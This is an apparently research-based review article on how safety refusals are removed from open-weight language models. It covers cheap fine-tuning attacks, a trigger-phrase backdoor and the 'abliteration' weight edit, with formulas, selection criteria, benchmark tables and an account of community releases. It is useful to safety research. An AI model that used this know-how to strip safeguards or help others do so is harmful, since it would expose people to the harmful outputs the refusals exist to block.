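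The computing soon cost little. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Faster methods cut the time to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. The result can be an adapter of less than 100 megabytes that other people add to their own copy of the model. Lermen and colleagues had withheld their altered weights because of the risk of misuse.

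The models tested in 2023 are long out of date, but fine-tuning can still undo safety training in open-weight models. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of it to remove its refusals. Other researchers have tried to train models that resist this kind of fine-tuning.

OpenAI's checks on customers' training examples were weak in 2023. Qi and colleagues submitted 100 openly harmful examples and, as far as they knew, triggered none of the checks. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs, but the training examples Zhan's team had used still got through when the team published.

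Even a good filter would have trouble catching training examples that contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model adopted an obedient persona and carried out innocent requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these conversations, yet training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3% when the test requests addressed the persona. The training also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.00 to 6.62.

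A provider can also test the finished model, but this can miss problems too. Qi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they ended with a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it.

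## The 2024 experiment that found a refusal direction

The fine-tuning experiments showed that refusals are easy to remove, but they didn't show where in the network refusals come from. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that each of 13 chat models had a direction in its residual stream that they could delete to stop the model refusing harmful requests, or add to make it refuse harmless ones. They could also build the deletion into the weights with a short calculation that needs no further training or example answers. Hobbyists soon adopted this calculation under the name abliteration.

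The models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. In 2023, Nina Panickssery, a member of the team, first proposed looking for a refusal direction.

### Finding the direction

A chat model receives the user's request inside a template. A few fixed tokens follow the request and mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When the model processes those tokens, it has read the whole request but hasn't started its answer. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at each of those tokens in every layer. For one token position in one layer, let $\mu$ be the average vector over the harmful requests and $\nu$ the average over the harmless ones. Their difference is $r$, and dividing it by its length gives the direction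 $\hat r$:

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but an invented example with three shows the arithmetic. If $\mu = (4, 1, 3)$ and $\nu = (1, 1, -1)$, then $r = \mu - \nu = (3, 0, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The second entry is zero because the two averages are equal there.

Averaging cancels out most of what is specific to individual requests and keeps whatever differs consistently between the two sets, which could include more than harmfulness. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and also differed from the harmful ones in subject. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews the research on removing refusals and cites a study by Petrov that used harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. In that study, the difference between the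 two averages gave no working refusal direction.

Each pair of a token position and a layer gives one candidate. Llama 3 8B has five such positions and 32 layers, so it has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tried each candidate on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests, and chose the one whose removal did most to lower the probability that the answer would begin like a refusal. The winner also had to meet three conditions:

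- Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may stand for little more than the word "I", with which many refusals begin, and deleting it would only block a word.

In Llama 3 8B the winner came from layer 12. The whole selection took about an hour for the largest models.

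### Removing the direction and adding it

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The product $\hat r^{\top}x$ is a single number that measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat r$. Take $x = (2, 5, 1)$ in the example. The product is $0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the part to subtract is $2\hat r = (1.2, 0, 1.6)$, and the result is $x' = (0.8, 5, -0.6)$. The product for $x'$ is $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, so nothing along $\hat r$ is left, and the 5 in the middle hasn't changed. The team did this at every token and in every layer so that no layer could add the direction back.

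The researchers then gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. After the direction was removed, the models refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. For example, Llama 3 8B had refused to write a defamatory article claiming that a U.S. president was addicted to heroin, but now wrote one in the style of a tabloid.

The team scored each answer in two ways. One score looked for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other came from Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained to detect harmful content. The scores could disagree, and checking for phrases alone would have misjudged some answers. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the altered Gemma 7B gave a recipe based on baking soda and Epsom salt, which contained no refusal and which Llama Guard 2 labelled safe. An altered Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal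 but then gave the harmful outline anyway.

For the opposite test, they added $r$ to the activations at the layer it came from:

$$x' = x + r$$

In the example, adding $r$ to the average harmless activation gives $(1, 1, -1) + (3, 0, 4) = (4, 1, 3)$, which is the average harmful one. Adding $r$ made the models start refusing harmless requests in a test set of 100. Gemma 7B would no longer list the health benefits of yoga, because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

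The two tests together are much stronger evidence than the difference between the averages alone. A direction that merely accompanied refusal, as a difference in topic might, could still separate the two sets of requests, but there would be no reason to expect deleting it to stop refusals or adding it to start them.

### The same operation as a change to the weights

Deleting the direction while the model runs requires special software. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. Every contribution to the residual stream comes out of some matrix $W$, whether in the attention blocks, the MLPs or the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start. The edit removes the direction from each column of each of these matrices:

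$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

The column $(1, 2, 3)$ has a component of 3 along the example's $\hat r$. Subtracting that component gives $(1, 2, 3) - (1.8, 0, 2.4) = (-0.8, 2, 0.6)$. The matrix's output is a weighted sum of its columns, so once every column has been changed this way, the output has no component along $\hat r$.

The proof takes one line. Let $x$ be the stream just before a matrix acts, and $t$ the input to the matrix, so that the stream afterwards is $x + Wt$. Deleting the direction from this gives

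$$(x + Wt) - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}(x + Wt) = (x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x) + W't = x + W't$$

The last step holds if $x$ already has no component along $\hat r$. This is true because the edit also applies to the matrices that produce the first vectors, and nothing added later has such a component either. The results for deleting the direction from activations therefore also hold for the edited weights.

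The change to each matrix, $\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$, has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. The edited file is the same size as the original and runs in the same software.

The equivalence depends on the model's design. Some models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, and Young notes that part of the deleted direction then gets through. Normalisation can rescale each entry by a different amount. For instance, doubling the first entry of $(-0.8, 2, 0.6)$ gives a vector that again has a component along $\hat r$, equal to $-0.48$.

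### One edit against prompts optimised one by one

The team compared the edit with prompt attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that includes a classifier for judging whether an attack succeeded. GCG, the strongest of these attacks, uses the model's gradients to optimise a separate string for each request. Other attacks used either handwritten templates or a single optimised string for all requests.

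| Model | Weight edit | Weight edit, no system prompt | String optimised for each request | One string for all requests | Human-written templates | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 73.3% | 28.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 75.5% | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | – | – | 42.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
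| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the two smaller Qwen models, one edit did as well as 159 separate searches. On Llama 2, the separate searches did better when the model ran with its default system prompt. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model complied with 22.6% of requests with that prompt and 79.9% without it.

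Llama 2's default system prompt contains instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording seems to explain little of the gap between the edited models. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B, its attack success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. They also tried 12 system prompts on both edited 7-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general. If so, the edit removed its trained tendency to refuse but left its ability to follow an instruction to refuse.

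Anyone who runs a model at home can leave out the system prompt, so 79.9% is the more realistic figure for a downloaded Llama 2. Setting it against the 34.5% for GCG isn't fair, though, because someone who attacks a downloaded model with prompts can also leave out the system prompt, and the comparison includes no GCG result without it.

Prompt attacks have also improved. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) used the same 159 requests to test an attack that combines a fixed template with a suffix found by random search. The attack succeeded on 57.9% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 91.2% to Llama 3 8B, compared with 32.7% and 1.9% for GCG. The 2024 comparison therefore doesn't show that editing a model is more effective than prompt attacks in general.

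### What the edit cost, and what it damaged

Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could remove the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. *Badllama 3* showed that fine-tuning cost about the same. Their method takes less preparation, since it uses a few hundred requests and no example answers. The team judged that it made refusals only marginally easier to remove, because fine-tuning could already remove them.

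The edit did little damage to general ability. Across the 13 models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.5 points on average, with changes ranging from −2.0 to +0.2. Most of the changes on this and similar tests were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%.

On TruthfulQA, however, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all 13 models scored lower after the edit, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics the models had learned to refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version answered differently. Yang and colleagues had also seen TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning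 removed refusals.

Some of this loss came from the way the team estimated the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to learn a direction instead of subtracting averages. They trained it so that deleting it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. Deleting the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while deleting the learned one lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the learned directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less and removed refusals about as well.

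Deleting a direction also assumes that harmless requests should have a component of zero along it. This is nearly true in the toy example, where the average component along $\hat r$ is −0.2 for harmless activations and 4.8 for harmful ones. If the averages had been 3 and 8, setting both to zero would have disturbed harmless requests too. Young names this offset as one cause of side effects and describes several later methods designed to avoid them.

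### A prompt that suppressed the same direction

The team then looked at what happens inside a model when a prompt jailbreak works. They used the smallest Qwen, with 1.8 billion parameters, and one adversarial suffix, a string that gets past the model's refusals when appended to a harmful request. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, first alone, then with the suffix, and then with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

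The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random string, but it dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. Arditi and colleagues traced some of the drop to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction. An attention head is a part of the attention block that copies information from earlier tokens. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but with the suffix they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction.

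If this held generally, searching over prompts and searching over weights would be two ways to switch off the same mechanism. But the experiment covers only one suffix in one small model, and the team says it doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. It also shows only that the direction was weak when the suffix succeeded, not that the weakness caused the success. A stronger test would restore the direction while keeping the suffix, to see whether the refusals come back.

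Evidence from a few other models supports this. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress a second refusal direction, which deleting the first does not affect. The suffixes greatly reduced it and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can suppress such a direction, but not that ordinary jailbreaks do, since these suffixes were optimised for that purpose.

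### One direction or several

The experiments in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* show that each model tested has a direction whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition causes it. The title suggests that this is the only such direction, but others could have the same effect, and the method wouldn't reveal them because it selects only one candidate. Arditi and colleagues described their result as "more of an existence proof" and left better ways of finding the direction to later work.

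Wollschläger and colleagues went looking for more of them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained sets of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to one another, so that every mixture

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

would work as a refusal direction. Because the $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, the mixtures fill a cone and not the whole space around it. With two vectors, for example, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The team drew 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

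Deleting one direction may be enough, even though there are many, because the directions depend on each other. If two directions could each produce a refusal independently, deleting one would leave the other working. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction at a right angle to the averaged one, then deleted each in turn, and each deletion weakened the other direction in later layers. The right angle means only that subtracting one vector leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network. Later layers can still use one to compute the other.

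They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions count as independent only if deleting either one leaves the other at its usual strength in every layer. Several directions met it. Individually, these directions removed refusals less effectively, and each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting them together worked better with each one added, and deleting four removed refusals more effectively than deleting the averaged direction. This is good evidence that the model has more than one mechanism for refusing. However, the directions may be less distinct than they look, because the team trained them all towards the same target answers, which it had generated using the averaged direction.

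Piras and colleagues looked for several related directions without requiring them to be at right angles to one another. They used a self-organising map, which fits a grid of points to a cloud of data, to place 16 points across a model's activations on 4,000 harmful requests. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gave 16 candidate directions, most of them fairly similar. They then ran an automated search over combinations of two to seven directions, kept those that produced the most harmful answers on a validation set, and tested them on HarmBench.

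| Model | Nothing removed | One averaged direction | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 15.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.1% | 78.0% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 38.9% | 93.1% | 96.3% |

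Removing several directions worked better than removing one in every model, and the gap was very large for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Some of the gain could come from the search used to find the combinations, which ran up to 512 trials and had a judge score the model's actual answers. The single direction was chosen without such a search. A fairer comparison would give a single direction the same number of trials.

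The two papers' starting points also differ. Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B with its system prompt, but got zero. Their unaltered Qwen 7B complied with 43.4% of the requests, compared with 7.0% in the earlier comparison. Both papers used HarmBench's requests and classifier, so details of the set-up must matter a great deal, and the two papers' figures shouldn't be compared directly.

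### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Researchers also dispute what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" after its effect and warned that it might represent something like harm or danger. If so, a model without it would no longer detect that a request is harmful. Alternatively, the model may still detect the harm but answer anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template that follows it. Leaving out the template tokens after the request lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms partly at those tokens.

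Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. The researchers instead used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled harmless requests that the model had accepted. The refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the first point and whether the model will refuse at the second.

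Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each point. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make the model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

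The test shows that the two directions do different things, but it shows less clearly what the refusal direction represents. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it also resembles a refusal. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which taken literally would mean that the model now considered them harmful. More likely, the direction pushes the model towards words of refusal in general. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe it as carrying surface-level signals of refusal.

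The results from Zhao and colleagues also help explain a disagreement about adversarial suffixes. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that these suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that they heavily suppressed the refusal direction. Both findings can be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Across three kinds of jailbreak, Zhao and colleagues found cases where the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Persuasive rewordings sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal as well. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar separation for some harmful requests in languages other than English, which the models represented as harmful without activating the refusal direction enough to refuse.

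Fine-tuning also left the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations still marked those requests as harmful about as strongly as before. An uncensored model may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it no longer refuses the harmful ones.

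### Which directions are enough to control refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an incomplete request or one they can't fulfill. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, pairs of them typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular.

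Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The main figures are weak evidence for this because the researchers measured them at strengths where Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful and 93% of harmless requests whichever direction they used, which left little room for the directions to differ. The results at lower strengths are more informative, and they also show refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together, although the directions for non-safety refusals took effect a little more gradually.

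The wording of the refusals did change depending on the direction. A direction computed from requests that treated the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that the model wasn't human. One computed from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of simpler features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to particular styles or subjects. The 11 directions could therefore be different mixtures of these features, each including some of the core.

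Removing directions gave less uniform results. Deleting the direction for one kind of refusal usually changed few answers on a shared pool of harmful requests that the models had refused. Deleting the general safety direction stopped 1.8% of the refusals in Gemma, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 12.5% in Qwen. The researchers then computed another direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds, and deleting it stopped 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1%, respectively. The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that removing it made safety refusals collapse, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, deleting the mixed direction, a single vector, removed most refusals in all three models.

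The dispute is partly about two different questions: how a model represents refusal, and how much a person must change to control whether it refuses. On the first, the cones, the independent directions and the features specific to certain styles are all evidence against a single direction being the full answer. On the second, Young points out that a representation with many dimensions doesn't prove that removing refusal requires deleting many directions. Each further deletion takes away some of the model's capacity, so someone making an uncensored model has a reason to stop at one if one is enough. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a single averaged direction brought compliance to 88.1%, and the best combination added less than six points. In Llama 2 7B, the same researchers found that deleting one direction had no effect and deleting seven brought compliance to 59.1%.

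## Abliterated Llama 3: from a research result to a community practice

Hobbyists were editing refusals out of models before Arditi and colleagues published their research paper on the method on 17 June 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already described the method on 27 April in an Alignment Forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and the team shared a notebook of working code. They didn't think the post created a new risk, partly because anyone could already download the base models, which had no safety training.

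In the seven weeks between, a developer known as FailSpy turned the notebook into a series of edited models. The hosting company Featherless's listing, *llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024), dates his version of Meta's Llama 3 70B to 7 May, ten days after the post. He admitted that he knew little about the side effects. In Hugging Face's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, he credited the researchers and wrote that he "obviously" hadn't tested the smaller model extensively. He warned that it might still refuse or lecture, and asked users to report any quirks.

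FailSpy kept revising the edit. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2*, the second version used more data to locate the refusal direction and answered with fewer disclaimers. It came out under the name of Cognitive Computations, the group behind Hartford's Dolphin models, so the people who had been filtering refusals out of training data adopted the new method almost at once. Featherless' *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3* (2024) dates the third version to 20 May. By 3 June, FailSpy's Hugging Face collection of third-generation models had 17 entries.

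FailSpy also coined the word "abliterated", a blend of "ablate" and "obliterated", to set his models apart from "uncensored" fine-tunes. He explained the name in the model card for the third version, which another account reposted on Hugging Face as *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*. He wrote there that fine-tuning was still better for broad changes in behaviour, but that an edit needed much less data and kept more of the original model's knowledge. He added that the third version seemed to hallucinate less than the earlier ones, which implies that the earlier edits had done some harm.

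On 13 June 2024, Maxime Labonne, who maintains a free online course on language models, brought the method to a wider audience with *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial on Hugging Face's community blog. He had simplified FailSpy's code, which FailSpy had adapted from the researchers' notebook. Labonne also noted that the method works for traits other than refusal, citing a model that FailSpy had edited to sound melancholic.

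Abliteration proved less general than the "any" in Labonne's title suggested. After trying it on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, he wrote in Hugging Face's *Qwen3-8B-abliterated* that no single strategy suited every size and that the models' reasoning mode complicated the process. An edit could sometimes be transferred between models, however. Hugging Face's *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated* describes storing the difference between the original Llama 3 and FailSpy's edited version as an adapter, then merging it into Llama 3.1. The resulting model was fully uncensored in its maker's tests but, according to the card, still needs more rigorous evaluation.

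### Daredevil-8B and its repair

Labonne's worked example was Daredevil-8B, a model he had made by merging the weights of other Llama 3 8B models. He chose it because it had the highest MMLU score of any model its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Before the edit, it scored well above Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model. After removing its refusals, Labonne ran two suites of benchmarks again, and the edited model scored lower on every benchmark.

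Arditi and colleagues had claimed "minimal effect on other capabilities", and the 13 models they edited lost only half a point on MMLU on average. One likely reason for the difference is how Labonne chose the direction. He read the model's answers to four harmful requests under 20 candidate directions and kept one that worked on all four. Arditi and colleagues had also rejected any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. Labonne did no such check, so he could have picked a direction whose removal suppressed refusals but also did a lot of other damage.

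He decided to repair the model with more training. He had found Llama 3 8B brittle and expected additional supervised fine-tuning to lower the scores further, so he used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The run took about 6 hours and 45 minutes on six GPUs.

Labonne reported that this recovered most of the lost performance, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not improve. He suspected that the preference data contained too little mathematics. That would fit the idea that the training taught the model new things as well as, or instead of, undoing the damage. Running the same DPO on the unedited Daredevil-8B would have helped to distinguish new learning from repair. If its scores had risen as much, the training would have been a general improvement that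 offset the loss without repairing it.

The DPO repair also required example answers and training, and much of the edit's appeal was that it needed neither. Labonne published no refusal rate for the model before or after the repair, so his results don't show whether the extra training brought any refusals back.

### Why removing one direction can harm other abilities

The edit deletes a direction from every token the model processes, whether or not the request is harmful. Other abilities suffer if they use that direction too. Suppose the model keeps track of something unrelated, such as whether a number is negative, along a direction $f$ of length 1. A later layer reads it by computing $f^{\top}x$. After the edit has removed the refusal direction $\hat r$, the same layer gets

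$$f^{\top}x' = f^{\top}x - (f^{\top}\hat r)(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

The last term is the error. It is zero if $f$ is at a right angle to $\hat r$, or if the activation had no component along $\hat r$. In the three-entry example from the previous section, $\hat r = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and the activation is $x = (2, 5, 1)$. If $f = (1, 0, 0)$, the later layer should read 2, but after the edit it reads $2 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0.8$.

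Some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid. A space with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and many researchers think language models represent far more features than they have dimensions. A poor estimate of the refusal direction adds to the overlap.

Abliteration can also damage a model by shrinking its weights. Subtracting a component from a column of weights can only shorten the column. In the earlier example, the column $(1, 2, 3)$ became $(-0.8, 2, 0.6)$, and its length fell from about 3.7 to 2.2. Young notes that changing the size of the weights changes the scale of the activations, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

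The effects may not show up on a standard benchmark. Young cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never prompted refusals. Labonne did not investigate which of these mechanisms lowered Daredevil-8B's scores.

### What later refinements try to preserve

Community developers have since modified the edit to disturb harmless requests less. Hugging Face's *Projected Abliteration* (2025), a community article, proposes leaving alone the part of the refusal direction that lies along the average harmless activation. With $r$ for the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, as before, and $\hat\nu$ for the harmless average scaled to length 1, the new direction is

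$$r_{\text{proj}} = r - (\hat\nu^{\top}r)\,\hat\nu$$

In the example, $r = (3, 0, 4)$ and the harmless average is $(1, 1, -1)$, which gives $r_{\text{proj}} \approx (3.33, 0.33, 3.67)$. The harmless average had a component of −0.2 along the old direction and has none along the new one. Deleting the new direction therefore leaves the harmless average unchanged, at least in the layer where the averages come from. Activations for individual harmless requests can still change, since they differ from the average.

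The article's author justifies this with a measurement on Google's Gemma 3 12B, where the refusal direction pointed partly away from the harmless average, as in the example. The author thinks the direction combines a push towards refusal with a push away from normal helpfulness, and sees no reason to interfere with the second. The edited Gemma answered harmful test prompts, often with disclaimers, which the author takes as a sign that it still recognised the harm.

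A commenter who was building an automated abliteration tool doubted this explanation. He argued that models are trained on harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals, so nothing in training would lead a model to represent refusing and not helping separately. He had also tried an equivalent change in his own tool, and it slightly worsened scores on a measure that combined refusals with how much the model's predictions on harmless requests changed. He acknowledged that the idea might still be right in general.

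In another refinement, magnitude-preserving methods rescale each row of a weight matrix to its original length after the edit. This keeps activations closer to their usual scale. But each row produces one entry of the output, so rescaling the rows by different amounts can restore some of the direction that the edit removed, for the same reason that normalisation inside a model can.

Young notes that both refinements are "documented mainly in blog posts". His preprint provides one of the few controlled tests. He used an automated search to edit ten models, once with the plain averaged direction and once with a method that combines the two refinements. Each search had 100 trials and the same limit on how far the model's first-token predictions could move on harmless prompts. The refined method left fewer refusals in all ten models. Qwen2.5-32B still refused 3.9% of harmful requests after the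 refined method, compared with 47.4% after the plain one. For Olmo-3.1-32B the figures were 65.0% and 68.3%, a gap well within the variation Young found between repeated runs.

This is good evidence that the refinements remove more refusals for a given shift in predictions, but weaker evidence that they protect abilities, because a small shift at the first token doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is sound. Young also tested a version of the refined method that corrects for the way some models normalise their outputs. On Gemma-4-31B, this version lowered refusals by a further 19.9 points, but it also lowered the average score on five capability benchmarks by 21.4 points.

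### Twenty-three variants of one model

Most abliterated models come with no independent test. Abliterlitics, an open-source project that examines edited models, provides some of this testing in its self-published comparison *Gemma 4 E4B*. The comparison covers 23 altered versions of a small Google reasoning model, chosen for their popularity and recency. The project gave each version 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, had another language model judge the answers, and ran a set of capability benchmarks. Four of the 23 were not abliterations, although some of their names suggested they were.

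The table shows the original and five of the variants. A tensor is one block of weights, such as a matrix.

| Change to the model | Tensors changed | Harmful requests answered | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.8% | 87.0% | 44.0% | 86.0% | – |
| Small edit to attention blocks | 21 | 93.8% | 87.9% | 44.1% | 84.5% | 0.002 |
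| Edit mainly to MLPs | 152 | 85.8% | 87.5% | 44.0% | 85.2% | 0.004 |
| Edit to attention blocks and MLPs | 89 | 100.0% | 87.1% | 43.5% | 81.5% | 0.054 |
| Large edit across all layers | 381 | 72.0% | 66.0% | 32.4% | 71.5% | 1.102 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, with no edit | 294 | 40.0% | 69.8% | 31.6% | 78.2% | 0.074 |

The original model's 30.8% compliance rate is misleadingly high because it answered all 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It answered only 23 of the other 300 requests, or about 8%.

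Several edits removed most refusals and barely changed the scores for mathematics and knowledge. The large edit seriously damaged the model, which still refused more often than versions with far smaller changes. Twenty-four of its answers to the harmful requests were empty, and 39 ran to the length limit. It was also the most downloaded of the 23, with 796,331 downloads, compared with 55,337 for the next. Abliterlitics attributed this to publicity, including a story that an AI agent had built the model by itself.

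The number of tensors changed is a poor predictor of damage to a model's abilities. Another version altered the same 381 tensors, but by about a seventh as much on average. It kept its abilities but answered the same number of harmful requests as the original.

Even careful edits had some side effects. All 23 variants scored lower than the original on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the one that never refused lost 8.1 points. Arditi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in all 13 of their models, so the drop is probably real. One variant matched the original at following instructions, and the rest did worse.

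The comparison also includes the claim that abliteration can improve a model's mathematics by shortening its reasoning, but chance is at least as good an explanation for the higher scores. Sixteen variants scored higher than the original on GSM8K, but by two points at most, and some are near-copies of each other. The highest-scoring variant wrote longer answers than the original, averaging 419 characters against 331.

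Two of the variants have bit-for-bit identical weights, yet one answered 98.5% of the harmful requests and the other 99.3%, and their GSM8K scores differed by almost half a point. These gaps are due to chance, so differences of that size between other variants are not meaningful.

Abliterlitics treats KL divergence as its most important measure and reports that damage becomes visible only above about 0.3. Its own results don't support this threshold, because the fine-tuned model in the last row of the table lost 17 points on mathematics and 12 on MMLU-Pro with a divergence of 0.074. The project measured divergence only at the first token of the answer, so it could easily have missed a model that starts normally and then reasons badly.

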